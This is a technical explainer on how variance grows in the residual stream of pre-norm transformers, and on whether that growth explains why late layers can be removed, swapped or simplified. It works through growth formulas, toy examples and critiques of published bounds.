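# Variance growth in the residual stream of deep transformers and its relation to layer redundancy

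## The residual stream, normalization and redundant layers

A transformer is the kind of neural network that almost all current language models use. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token by a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B, a much-studied model from Meta, has 32 layers, and the 70B version has 80. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the token's vector instead of overwriting it. The running total is the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and through which all layers pass information to one another. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

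In most trained models the residual stream grows with depth, often by orders of magnitude between the first layer and the last. Many of these models also contain layers, mostly late ones, that researchers can delete with hardly any loss of performance. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) attributes the weak contribution of later layers, which it calls the curse of depth, to this growth. Other researchers dispute the connection, and part of the dispute comes from loose use of the words "variance" and "redundant".

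### The pre-norm layer

Each layer consists of two sublayers. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, then works on each token separately. In the design that predominates today, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DepthBench*, a normalization step comes before each sublayer, hence the name *pre-norm* or Pre-LN. Write $h_l$ for a token's residual stream as it enters layer $l$, counting from 1. In the form that Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) use in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, with small changes of notation, the layer computes

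$$\hat h_l = h_l + \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$

$$h_{l+1} = \hat h_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat h_l))$$

Each sublayer reads a normalized copy of the stream and adds its output to the unnormalized original. (Attention also reads the normalized streams of other tokens, which the notation leaves out.) In the two equations, the stream can shrink only if an update happens to point against it. The model normalizes the stream itself only after the last layer, just before turning it into scores for the next token.

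The *update* of layer $l$ is $h_{l+1} - h_l$, which equals the attention output plus the MLP output. The *relative update size* is the length of the update divided by the length of $h_l$.

### Normalization and the gain

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) introduced layer normalization in *Layer Normalization* to speed up training, with recurrent networks chiefly in mind. For a vector $h$ with $d$ entries, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it returns

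$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma} + b$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The *gain* $g$ and the bias $b$ are vectors that the model learns. The mean and standard deviation come from the entries of that one vector, so a transformer normalizes every token on its own.

Most recent models use a simpler version. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the subtraction of the mean and divided by the root mean square of the entries instead:

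$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{i} h_i^2}}$$

Before the gain is applied, the output of RMSNorm has length $\sqrt{d}$, whatever the length of its input $h$. When the entries of $h$ average zero, RMSNorm and LayerNorm divide by the same number. "Root Mean Square Layer Normalization" reports that RMSNorm matched LayerNorm's quality closely with 7 to 64 percent less running time.

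Normalization divides out the length of the stream, so the sublayer receives only its direction. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, consider this a flaw of pre-norm. Two tokens whose streams point the same way but differ in length can get nearly the same update from a layer. That update changes the short stream a lot and the long one very little. Figliolia and Millidge argue that a layer can fit the size of its updates to the typical length of the stream, but not to the length of each token's stream.

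The gain starts at 1 but can change during training, so in a trained model the vector that enters a sublayer need not have length $\sqrt{d}$. If all the gains in front of an MLP were 0.3, its inputs would be about a third of that length. In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) examined 16 pretrained models from 9 families and found that the gains tend to increase with depth, most clearly in front of the MLP. The stream and the normalized copy that a sublayer reads can therefore have different lengths, and both lengths can grow with depth. A larger gain can help a late layer produce a larger update, but the updates may still grow more slowly than the stream.

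### Variance and norm

*Residual variance* is the variance of a token's stream across its $d$ dimensions, averaged over tokens. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, write it for $n$ tokens as

$$\mathrm{var} = \frac{1}{nd}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(h_{i,j} - \bar h_i\right)^2$$

where $\bar h_i$ is the mean of token $i$'s entries. Other researchers report the L2 norm, the ordinary length of the vector: the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a single token the two are tied together by

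$$\lVert h\rVert^2 = d\,\left(\mathrm{Var}(h) + \bar h^2\right)$$

and when the entries average zero this reduces to $\lVert h\rVert^2 = d\,\mathrm{Var}(h)$, the squared norm equal to width times variance.

A toy stream with four dimensions, $(3, -1, -3, 1)$, has entries that average zero and squares that sum to 20, so its variance is 5 and its norm is $\sqrt{20}$, about 4.47. Normalization with a gain of 1 divides the stream by $\sqrt 5$ and yields roughly $(1.34, -0.45, -1.34, 0.45)$, whose norm is 2, the square root of the dimension. Multiplying the stream by ten gives $(30, -10, -30, 10)$, which has variance 500 and norm 44.7 but the same normalized copy. If the sublayer maps this copy to the update $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, of norm 2, the relative update size is 0.45 for the original stream and 0.045 for the scaled one.

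The example also shows how comparisons between papers can mislead. A tenfold rise in norm is a hundredfold rise in variance, so the same growth looks much larger on a variance plot. Norm also grows with width, so a model with four times the width has twice the norm at equal variance.

Averaging variance over tokens needs more care than it usually gets, because in many models the first token's residual stream has a very large norm. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, report a 310-fold norm spike at the first position in layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B. If one token in a thousand has a norm 310 times that of the others, the average variance is about 97 times that of an ordinary token. A reported variance is therefore hard to interpret unless one knows whether it includes the first token.

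### Why pre-norm became standard

The original transformer of 2017 placed the normalization on the stream itself, after each addition:

$$\hat h_l = \mathrm{Norm}(h_l + \mathrm{Attn}_l(h_l))$$

$$h_{l+1} = \mathrm{Norm}(\hat h_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\hat h_l))$$

In this *post-norm* design, every sublayer ends by resetting the stream to a standard length, so the length can grow from layer to layer only through the gains.

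Post-norm models were hard to train without a warm-up, a period in which the learning rate starts tiny and climbs slowly. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) reported that a German-to-English translation model scored 8.45 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, without a warm-up and around 34 with one. They traced the problem to large gradients near the output at the start of training, proved that pre-norm avoids them, and trained pre-norm models without a warm-up to comparable quality in less time. Their proof uses the fact that, at initialization, the expected squared norm of a pre-norm stream rises linearly with depth. The final normalization divides by the length of that stream, which also scales the gradients down. This growth, which Sun, Song and colleagues later held responsible for weak layers, is one of the reasons deep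 transformers became easy to train.

Post-norm models have weak layers too. Sun and colleagues deleted layers from BERT-Large, an older post-norm model, and found that the late layers were important and the early ones dispensable. Their own small post-norm model showed the same pattern. This is some evidence that a model can have dispensable layers without growing variance in the residual stream, though the cause in post-norm may well be different. Pre-norm remains the usual choice, and Wang and colleagues note that developers have begun to adopt redesigned residual connections in large models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.

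### Removable, interchangeable, replaceable

A layer is *redundant* if one can remove, swap or simplify it with little loss of performance. A layer can be redundant under one of these operations but not another.

A layer is *removable* if the model does nearly as well when the stream skips it, so that $h_{l+1} = h_l$. Skipping is possible because each layer adds its output to the stream, so the next layer still receives a vector similar to its usual input. Sun and colleagues deleted single layers from Qwen3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek models without retraining and tested the shortened models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Deleting a later layer, particularly one beyond the 18th, often barely lowered the score.

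The *causal score* that Muhtar and colleagues use is also based on skipping a layer, but it measures how much the updates of all subsequent layers change. The two tests can give different results. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half has little effect on what the layers above it compute, but harms the model's prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an early layer does. A low causal score in that model is a sign that the late layers work independently of one another, not that they do nothing.

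Layers are *interchangeable* if swapping them has little effect on the model's loss. The *permutation score* is the relative change in loss after swapping two layers, averaged over all pairs, so a score near zero means that layer order hardly matters. Interchangeable layers are not necessarily redundant, however. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) ran the middle layers of Llama 2 7B in random or reversed order. Performance declined gradually, and by less than when they skipped those layers, so the layers still contributed when out of order. When they replaced the middle layers with copies of the central one, performance quickly fell to the level of random guessing, which shows that the middle layers do different jobs.

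Another reason for caution is that greater interchangeability between layers can accompany better use of depth. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) trained models that start shallow and gain depth during training by copying their middle layers. These models relied more on their late layers than conventionally trained models did, and their middle blocks tolerated swapping better.

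Finally, a layer is *replaceable by a simpler map* if a linear function, one matrix multiplication plus a constant, can stand in for it. The *usefulness score* of Muhtar and colleagues is the fraction of layers for which this substitution raises the loss by more than 10 percent. Balogh (*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, 2026) ran the test on MLPs alone, replacing one at a time. In GPT-2 Large, no replacement raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by more than 3.7 percent. In Pythia-2.8B, the least harmful replacement raised it by 1.9 percent, and replacing the first layer's MLP raised it by 513 percent. A layer that a linear map can replace may still be indispensable, since the map can carry essential information. The model could do without the layer's nonlinearity, and with it some of the parameters and computation.

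All of these definitions depend on what counts as "little loss", which varies by task. In experiments by Sun, Pickett and colleagues, most of the alterations lowered scores faster on benchmarks of mathematical and abstract reasoning than on benchmarks of common sense, so a layer that looks removable on one benchmark may matter on another.

### Cause, companion or side issue

Growing residual variance may cause layer redundancy, merely accompany it, or have no bearing on it. Sun and colleagues hold that it is the cause, and Figliolia and Millidge call poor use of depth "a structural consequence" of the growing norm. If they are right, limiting the variance should make the late layers contribute more.

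Muhtar and colleagues provide a weaker kind of evidence. They trained models of 12 to 32 layers and saw the variance rise with depth while all three of their scores worsened, which they describe as an empirical association. A common cause, such as the number of layers itself, would produce the same pattern. Gahtan and colleagues warn about a related measurement, the similarity between the stream's states at different layers. Any running total changes little from one step to the next once it is large, so high similarity need not mean that layers are idle, although researchers often take it as a sign that they are. They prove that even if every layer's update were unrelated to the others, their measure of the number of distinct states in the stream would stay below 2, whatever the number of layers.

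Srivastava and Kanan went furthest in raising variance. They changed the gains so that each layer reads a smaller input and writes a larger update, which raised the residual variance of their 1.3-billion-parameter models to between 4 and 100 times that of the unmodified designs. The modified model reached the loss of an ordinary pre-norm model with an estimated 3.4 times less computation. Sun, Song and colleagues designed LayerNorm Scaling (LNS) to restrain variance instead, by multiplying the normalized input of layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$. When Kapl and colleagues tried LNS at two model sizes, the late layers contributed less than in the baseline.

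Different kinds of evidence support different conclusions about variance growth and layer redundancy. Theory shows how a sum of updates must grow, but it usually assumes independent random weights, and training violates that assumption. Measurements of variance, norm and update size in trained models can establish that growth and weak layers occur together. Removing, swapping or replacing layers identifies the ones a trained model can do without, but does not explain how they became redundant. Only experiments that change the variance during training directly test whether its growth causes redundancy, and they rarely change the variance alone. For example, Wang and colleagues found that LNS trained best at a learning rate five times that of plain pre-norm, so a comparison at the same rate would be between a well-tuned model and a badly tuned one.

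## How variance adds up from layer to layer

How fast residual variance rises depends on the size of each update and on its direction relative to the stream. If a sublayer adds the update $u$ to a token's stream $h$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(h+u) = \mathrm{Var}(h) + \mathrm{Var}(u) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(h,u)$$

The covariance $\mathrm{Cov}(h,u)$ is positive when the two vectors tend to be high in the same dimensions and low in the same dimensions. It equals $r\,\sigma_h\,\sigma_u$, where $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_u$ are the standard deviations of the vectors and $r$ is their correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. The identity holds exactly for any two vectors, so accounts of variance growth can differ only in what they assume about its last two terms.

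The toy stream $(3,-1,-3,1)$ has variance 5. Adding the update $(1,-1,1,-1)$, which has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the stream, gives $(4,-2,-2,0)$, which has variance 6. An update that points along the stream, also with variance 1, is roughly $(1.34,-0.45,-1.34,0.45)$. Adding it raises the variance from 5 to $(\sqrt 5+1)^2 \approx 10.5$, because the standard deviations add. The opposite update lowers the variance from 5 to about 1.5.

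Figliolia and Millidge argue that the stream's variance is unlikely to fall layer after layer. To offset the growth, updates would have to point against the stream consistently, which is unlikely in a space of thousands of dimensions. A layer's output also tends to resemble the stream, because the stream is its input.

### Linear, quadratic and exponential growth

A 32-layer model has 64 sublayers. If each token enters the first one with variance 1, and every update has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the stream, the variance grows linearly, by 1 per sublayer, to a final value of 65. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* (Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2025) works through the same case with vectors of length 1. After $L$ independent updates the expected squared norm is $L$, so the next layer would need an update of length about $\sqrt L$ to overwrite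 the stream.

If every update still has variance 1 but points in the same direction as the stream, the standard deviation rises by 1 with each update and ends at 65, so the variance ends at $65^2 = 4{,}225$. In this case, the norm grows linearly with depth and the variance grows quadratically.

The stream's variance grows exponentially only if the updates grow in proportion to the stream. For example, if each update is uncorrelated with the stream and has a quarter of its standard deviation, every sublayer multiplies the variance by $1 + 1/16$.

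| Updates | Variance after 64 sublayers | Variance after 128 sublayers |
|---|---|---|
| Variance 1, uncorrelated with the stream | 65 | 129 |
| Variance 1, pointing along the stream | 4,225 | 16,641 |
| A quarter of the stream's standard deviation, uncorrelated | 48 | 2,345 |

The exponential case has the lowest variance at 64 sublayers. "Exponential" describes how the variance grows as layers are added, so a very large variance in one trained model is not evidence of exponential growth.

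Aligned updates of constant size give only the quadratic growth in the table, so alignment alone does not explain exponential growth of the norm. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) attributes the exponential growth to updates that roughly align with the stream, but its growth factor, $\sqrt{1 + \lVert u\rVert^2/\lVert h\rVert^2}$, is the one for updates at right angles to the stream. That factor compounds exponentially only if the ratio $\lVert u\rVert/\lVert h\rVert$ stays constant from layer to layer.

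Between the independent and the aligned case lies a whole range. The variance of a sum of updates is the sum of their variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. *Loo-P beyond Language* (2026), a paper on transformers that run the same layers several times, derives the cumulative variance in this general form and treats uncorrelated updates as a special case. For $N$ updates of variance 1 with an average pairwise correlation of $r$, the total is

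$$N + N(N-1)\,r$$

If 64 updates each have unit variance and every pair has a correlation of only 0.1, the variance of their sum is 467, of which 403 comes from the correlations. The number of pairs grows with the square of the depth, so at this correlation level the correlations contribute more than the updates' own variances after 11 sublayers.

Such correlations are expected after training. Before training, the weights of different layers are independent random numbers, so the updates point in nearly unrelated directions. Training then changes each layer's weights according to the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream, which is much the same at every layer because it passes backwards along the same additive path. *Don't be lazy* (2025), which introduced the CompleteP recipe for rescaling updates and learning rates in deeper models, concludes that the learned changes to the updates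 are strongly correlated across layers, so their sum over $L$ layers is of order $L$, whereas independent changes would give $\sqrt L$.

Gahtan and colleagues found such correlation in trained models. They applied their measure of the number of distinct states to the updates, and the result stayed below 16 percent of the number of layers in every model. For a 32-layer model, this is about five distinct updates at most.

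### What limits growth in a pre-norm model

In a pre-norm model whose weights and gains have the same size at every layer, variance cannot grow exponentially with depth. Normalization removes the stream's length, so the sublayer's input, ignoring the bias, has length at most $g\sqrt d$, where $g$ is the largest gain. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) gives a bound of this type for attention that depends on the gain and the bias and holds however large the stream becomes.

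What the sublayer does to this input cannot lengthen it without limit. Attention takes a weighted average over tokens and multiplies by weight matrices, and a matrix can stretch a vector by no more than a fixed factor. An MLP with the common ReLU function multiplies by two matrices and, between them, sets negative entries to zero, which never lengthens a vector. Some recent MLPs multiply two projections of the input together, but a bounded input still gives a bounded output. There is therefore some number $K$ that no update can exceed in length. Since the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, after $N$ sublayers

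$$\lVert h_N\rVert \le \lVert h_0\rVert + N K$$

If updates don't get larger with depth, the norm can grow at most linearly and the variance at most quadratically. Exponential growth over many layers therefore requires larger updates in later layers, which take larger weights or gains. Trained models may well have these. Franke and colleagues suggest that later layers have to amplify their output to remain influential, and that they likely do so through the gains, since training usually penalizes large weights. The growth could compound. If every layer wrote an update as long as the stream and at right angles to it, the squared norm would double at each layer.

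*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves the linear and quadratic limits for Peri-LN, a design that directly caps every update by normalizing each sublayer's output as well as its input. Its results for ordinary pre-norm are weaker. Without weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, the training objective does not limit the size of the updates. With weight decay, the average absolute entry of the stream after $D$ layers is at most a multiple of $(1+C)^D$, where $C$ depends on the strength of the penalty.

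Both statements are consistent with the linear limit, which holds for whatever $K$ a given model has and does not restrict how large $K$ becomes during training. The exponential bound has the form of the proportional case because it allows each update to be a fixed multiple of the stream, however long the stream has become. It is only an upper bound, and the GPT-2 XL model that Kan and colleagues trained stayed below it.

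Xiong and colleagues worked out the rate of the linear growth at initialization for a simplified transformer in which attention starts by averaging evenly over all tokens. The stream begins with a squared norm of $d$, which corresponds to a variance of 1. The MLP reads a vector of squared norm $d$, its ReLU removes half of that in expectation, and so each MLP adds $d/2$. Attention adds almost nothing if the tokens are unrelated and average out, and up to $d$ if they are all alike. After $l$ layers the expected squared norm therefore satisfies

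$$\left(1+\tfrac{l}{2}\right)d \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\lVert h\rVert^2 \;\le\; \left(1+\tfrac{3l}{2}\right)d$$

At 32 layers, this gives a variance between 17 and 49. *Transforming Rank* (2026) reports that the variance of GPT-2's residual stream grows linearly at initialization and faster after training, with most of the growth in the final layers.

*Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) isolates the effect of update size in a toy experiment that replaces the sublayers of a 32-layer, width-2,048 stack with random noise of standard deviation $c$. The stream's growth depended almost entirely on $c$ and became rapid once $c$ passed roughly 0.7. The variance identity has no threshold at that value, because independent noise adds $c^2$ per step. Over 32 steps, this adds 8 for $c = 0.5$, about 16 for $c = 0.7$ and 32 for $c = 1$.

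### The bounds of Sun and colleagues

"The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models" states in its abstract that the variance of pre-norm models grows exponentially with depth. However, its Lemma 3.2 describes the growth as sub-exponential and places the variance after $L$ layers between a linear and an exponential function of $L$, up to constant factors.

Sun and colleagues start by assuming that the stream and the weights at every layer are independent and normally distributed around zero. Taken literally, this makes the covariance terms vanish, and growth is linear. In the proof, however, they keep a correlation factor for each sublayer. With $\sigma_l^2$ for the variance of the stream entering layer $l$, and $\sigma_l'$ for its standard deviation between attention and MLP, they arrive at

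$$\sigma_{l+1}^2 = \sigma_l^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_M^2 + r_A\,\sigma_l\,\sigma_A + r_M\,\sigma_l'\,\sigma_M$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_M^2$ are the variances of the attention and MLP updates, and $r_A$ and $r_M$ are the correlation factors. (The factor of 2 from the identity has disappeared into them.) The sizes of the updates depend only on the weights, as they should when every sublayer reads a normalized input. Once the stream is large, the terms proportional to $\sigma_l$ outweigh the constant ones. Sun and colleagues set their coefficient to 1 for simplicity, which leaves

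$$\sigma_{l+1}^2 = \sigma_l^2\left(1+\frac{1}{\sigma_l}\right) = \sigma_l^2 + \sigma_l$$

Each layer thus increases the variance by the current standard deviation. Starting from 1, the variance grows to 2, 3.4, 5.3 and 7.6 over the first four layers. It reaches 266 after 32 layers, about 1,030 after 64 and about 4,090 after 128. Doubling the depth nearly quadruples the variance, so the growth is quadratic.

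When $\sigma_{l+1}^2 = \sigma_l^2 + \sigma_l$, the standard deviation rises by less than one half per layer, because $(\sigma_l + \tfrac12)^2 = \sigma_l^2 + \sigma_l + \tfrac14$ is slightly more than $\sigma_{l+1}^2$. Starting from a variance of 1, the variance after $n$ layers is therefore below $(1+n/2)^2$, or 289 for 32 layers. A coefficient other than 1 on $\sigma_l$ would change the slope of the standard deviation, but the variance would still grow quadratically with depth.

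The exponential upper bound comes from a simplification in the proof. Iterating the recurrence gives a product of factors $1 + 1/\sigma_k$, one for each layer, and these factors shrink towards 1 as the stream grows. Sun and colleagues replace every $\sigma_k$ with $\sigma_1$, the value at the first layer. With $\sigma_1 = 1$, every factor becomes 2, and the bound for 32 layers is $2^{32}$, about 4.3 billion, whereas the recurrence gives 266. The bound is correct but far too loose to show that the variance grows exponentially.

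The argument for the lower bound has a different problem. Sun and colleagues insert linear growth, $\sigma_k^2 = k$, into the recurrence and get an estimate of order $\exp(\sqrt L)$, which is much larger than the growth they assumed. Linear growth is therefore inconsistent with a recurrence that has a constant positive correlation. Quadratic growth is consistent with it, because inserting $\sigma_k = k/2$ gives $\sigma_{k+1} \approx (k+1)/2$.

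The analysis therefore supports linear growth if updates are uncorrelated with the stream and quadratic growth if the correlation stays constant. This matters for the main argument of Sun and colleagues because their theorem that deep layers become near-identity maps relies on exponential growth. Muhtar and colleagues restate the theorem with exponential growth as an assumption. Variance in a trained model may still grow faster than quadratically, but Lemma 3.2 would not explain it because its updates have the same size at every layer.

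### Growth without normalization, and the sparsity bound

Without normalization, doubling the length of the residual stream vector about doubles the length of the sublayer's update, so variance grows exponentially with depth. Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, show that each layer multiplies the variance by $1+c$, where $c$ is a positive constant, provided that the update and the stream are only weakly correlated.

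In *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022) calculated the growth for a model at initialization with a linear MLP, no normalization, and attention that averages all tokens equally. By their formula, 32 layers multiply the expected squared norm by a factor between $2^{32}$, if the token vectors average to zero, and $4^{32}$, if they are identical.

An architecture can also make updates proportional to the stream's norm again, even when layer inputs are normalized. Figliolia and Millidge first tried to free their model from the effects of a growing norm by multiplying each update by the stream's current norm. Early in training, the updates pointed largely along the stream, so each layer multiplied the norm by a factor greater than one and the norm grew exponentially with depth. They found the design highly unstable and changed it.

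A model without normalization is also the basis of the theory that Muhtar and colleagues offer for sparsity, by which they mean any mechanism that leaves part of a model's weights, activations or connections inactive. Their Theorem 1 concerns the recursion

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + W_l D_l h_l$$

where $W_l$ is a random matrix and $D_l$ is a mask that sets some entries of the stream to zero before the matrix reads them. Two numbers describe each layer. The first, $\alpha_l$, limits how much the matrix can enlarge a vector: the expected squared length of its output is at most $\alpha_l$ times that of its input. The second, $\rho_l$, is the corresponding limit for the mask, so a mask that keeps each entry with probability one quarter has $\rho_l = 0.25$. The theorem states that

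$$\mathrm{Var}(h_L) \le \mathrm{Var}(h_0)\prod_{l=0}^{L-1}\left(1+\sqrt{\alpha_l\rho_l}\right)^2$$

where $\mathrm{Var}$ stands for the expected squared norm. A sparser mask has a smaller $\rho_l$ and gives a lower bound on the growth. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and 64 steps, the bound allows the variance to increase about 199,000-fold without a mask and about 516-fold if the mask keeps a quarter of the entries.

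The actual variance can be far below these figures, even within the recursion, because the proof allows for the worst case, in which every update points along the stream. If the random weights average zero, as they do at initialization, the covariance term vanishes, and each step multiplies the variance by at most $1+\alpha\rho$. Over 64 steps, the variance then grows at most 1.9-fold without the mask and 1.2-fold with it. Sparsity still lowers the variance, but the variance would grow little even without it.

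Muhtar and colleagues describe the recursion as an abstract proxy for a transformer. It omits attention between tokens, the nonlinearity of the MLP and, most importantly, normalization, so its updates are proportional to the stream. In a normalized model, a mask on the sublayer's input would shrink every update by the same factor. Keeping a quarter of the entries would reduce the variance added by the updates to about a quarter of its unmasked value, whether the updates are independent or aligned, and would not change the form of growth.

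The theorem also requires the weights to be independent of the mask. Muhtar and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails when sparsity develops during training, for instance through weight decay, because the weights and the mask then change together. Their evidence that sparsity restrains variance in real models comes from the models they trained.

### Scaled initialization

The most common precaution against variance growth is to make the initial updates smaller. In *scaled initialization*, which Sun and colleagues trace to GPT-2 and Megatron-LM, developers divide the initial weights that produce each sublayer's output by $\sqrt{2L}$, where $2L$ is the number of sublayers in a model with $L$ layers. With 64 sublayers, the divisor is 8, so an update that would have had variance 1 starts with variance $1/64$.

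If the updates are independent, 64 of them now add a total variance of 1, and the stream ends at 2 instead of 65. The result is the same at any depth, because the divisor grows with the number of updates. Square-root scaling is also the right choice in a model without normalization if the weights are independent. Noci and colleagues show that multiplying the updates by a factor of order $1/\sqrt L$ keeps the expected norm finite as the number of layers $L$ goes to infinity.

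Aligned updates need a larger divisor. With a divisor of $\sqrt{64} = 8$, each of the 64 updates raises the standard deviation by $1/8$, so it grows from 1 to 9 and the variance reaches 81. That is far below the 4,225 reached without scaling, but it still depends on depth. With 128 sublayers and a divisor of $\sqrt{128}$, the variance reaches about 152. To make the final variance independent of depth, the divisor must be the number of sublayers, which gives a variance of 4.

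*MuCon* (2026) expresses the choice of scaling as an exponent $a$, with every update multiplied by $L^{-a}$. If the updates are independent, the variance they add scales as $L^{1-2a}$, which stays bounded for $a \ge \tfrac12$. If they are aligned, it scales as $L^{2-2a}$, which stays bounded for $a \ge 1$. CompleteP uses $a = 1$, consistent with its finding that the learned changes align across layers.

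The argument for square-root growth therefore assumes independent weights, and some networks lack them even before training. *Correlated initialization of deep residual networks* (2026) describes earlier work on networks whose initial weights vary smoothly from one layer to the next. In the simplest example, all layers start with identical weights, so the calculation for aligned layers is the better approximation from the first step.

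In ordinary transformers, scaled initialization sets the size of the updates only at the start, and training can enlarge the weights afterwards. Kan and colleagues instead build a constant such as 0.1 into the architecture. It multiplies every update throughout training, which reduces the depth-dependent term in their bound on the norm of Peri-LN models by the same factor.

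## Why a large stream can make a layer's update negligible

An update of length 2 changes a stream of length 4 a lot and a stream of length 400 hardly at all, which connects variance growth with weak late layers. The relative update size, the update's length divided by the stream's, measures this effect. When the entries of both vectors average zero, it equals the ratio of their standard deviations, so the growth cases determine it directly.

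### Update size in each growth case

Suppose the stream starts with variance 1 and receives uncorrelated updates of variance 1. When update $l$ arrives, the stream has variance $l$ and standard deviation $\sqrt l$, so the update's standard deviation is $1/\sqrt l$ of the stream's. If the updates all point in the same direction as the stream, the stream's standard deviation is $l$ and the ratio is $1/l$. If the updates instead grow with the stream, so that each has a quarter of its standard deviation, the ratio stays at $1/4$ at any depth.

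| Updates | Variance after 64 sublayers | Relative size of update 1 | Update 16 | Update 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance 1, uncorrelated with the stream | 65 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Variance 1, pointing along the stream | 4,225 | 1 | 0.063 | 0.016 |
| A quarter of the stream's standard deviation, uncorrelated | 48 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation $l$ at sublayer $l$, uncorrelated | 89,441 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.22 |

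The final variance poorly predicts the relative size of late updates. In the last row, the stream ends with more than a thousand times the variance of the stream in the first row, yet its 64th update is larger relative to the stream. Srivastava and Kanan scale what each sublayer reads and writes by learned factors that follow a power of the layer's position. If the standard deviation of uncorrelated updates grows as $l^\beta$, their size relative to the stream approaches $\sqrt{(2\beta+1)/l}$, which still falls as $1/\sqrt l$ but is larger than for updates of constant variance.

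The variance identity implies that, for an uncorrelated update, the square of the relative update size equals the fraction by which the update raises the variance. An update that raises the variance by 6 percent has a relative size of about 0.25, whatever the variance was before. Updates are therefore large relative to the stream where the variance grows by a large percentage per layer, and small where that percentage has fallen. A weaker bound holds even for correlated updates. An update must be at least as long as the change it makes in the stream's length, so a layer that doubles the norm has written an update at least as long as the stream it received.

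When each update is proportional to the stream, the variance grows exponentially, but later updates do not shrink relative to the stream. After 128 sublayers, the variance is 18 times what it would be with uncorrelated updates of constant size, but the last update has a relative size of 0.25 instead of 0.088. Maintaining that relative size requires the last update to have about 47 times the standard deviation of the first. The early layers lose influence on the final stream. The last update supplies one seventeenth of the final variance, and the embedding supplies only one part in 2,345.

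If updates are uncorrelated and constant in size, each supplies the same share of the final variance. Early updates differ from late ones only in their effect on later layers. The first update makes up half the variance that the second sublayer receives, and the 64th makes up 1/65 of the variance that the final normalization receives.

### Only the perpendicular part turns the stream

The length of an update does not settle how much it changes what later layers read, because they read a normalized copy. Split the update $u$ into a part $u_\parallel$ that lies along the stream $h$ and a part $u_\perp$ at right angles to it. The parallel part only lengthens or shortens the stream, and the next normalization removes the difference. The perpendicular part turns the stream through an angle $\theta$ with

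$$\tan\theta = \frac{\lVert u_\perp\rVert}{\lVert h+u_\parallel\rVert}$$

The toy stream $(3,-1,-3,1)$ and the update $(1,-1,1,-1)$ are at right angles, so $\tan\theta$ equals the relative update size of 0.45 and the stream turns by 24 degrees. If the stream is ten times longer, the same update turns it by 2.6 degrees. The aligned update $(1.34,-0.45,-1.34,0.45)$ roughly doubles the variance of the original stream without turning it.

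In the fully aligned case, one could delete any of the 64 updates without changing a prediction. Variance grows quickly in this case, but every layer is redundant because of the direction of the updates, not their size. The parallel part of an update does have a lasting effect, because it lengthens the stream, so later updates of the same length turn it less. Figliolia and Millidge's architecture avoids this effect by scaling each update to the stream's current norm. They still remove the parallel part, because it makes the norm grow faster without turning the stream, and this faster growth weakens the gradients that reach earlier layers.

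An update that turns the stream by a small angle can still matter to the prediction. In a model with 4,096 dimensions and a normalized stream of length 64, a stream pointing in a random direction typically has a component of about 1 along any particular direction. An update with a relative size of 0.125 has length 8 on this scale. If the whole update lies along a direction that a later layer or the output matrix reads, it changes the stream's component in that direction by about eight times its typical value, although the stream as a whole turns by only 7 degrees. Relative update size limits how far a layer can turn the stream, but it does not determine the layer's effect on the prediction.

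### The ResiDual theorem

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ResiDual*, proved an early version of the claim that late pre-norm layers add little. They assumed that every sublayer's update is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance. The stream before sublayer $k$ is then a sum of $k-1$ such draws, and they approximated normalization by dividing this sum by its standard deviation. Each entry of the normalized stream then changes from one sublayer to the next by a normally distributed amount with variance

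$$\omega_k^2=\frac{2}{\sqrt k\left(\sqrt{k-1}+\sqrt k\right)}$$

For large $k$, this is close to $1/k$. At the 64th sublayer, an entry typically changes by 0.125, while the entries have a standard deviation of 1. Adding an $N$th sublayer therefore changes each entry of the normalized output by an amount of order $1/\sqrt N$. Xie and colleagues conclude that the extra layer cannot refine the output and that the model does not fully use its capacity.

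The theorem alone does not support that conclusion. In any sum of $N$ independent terms of equal size, each term changes the result by a relative amount of order $1/\sqrt N$, even though the terms together make up the whole sum. The independence assumption also holds only before training.

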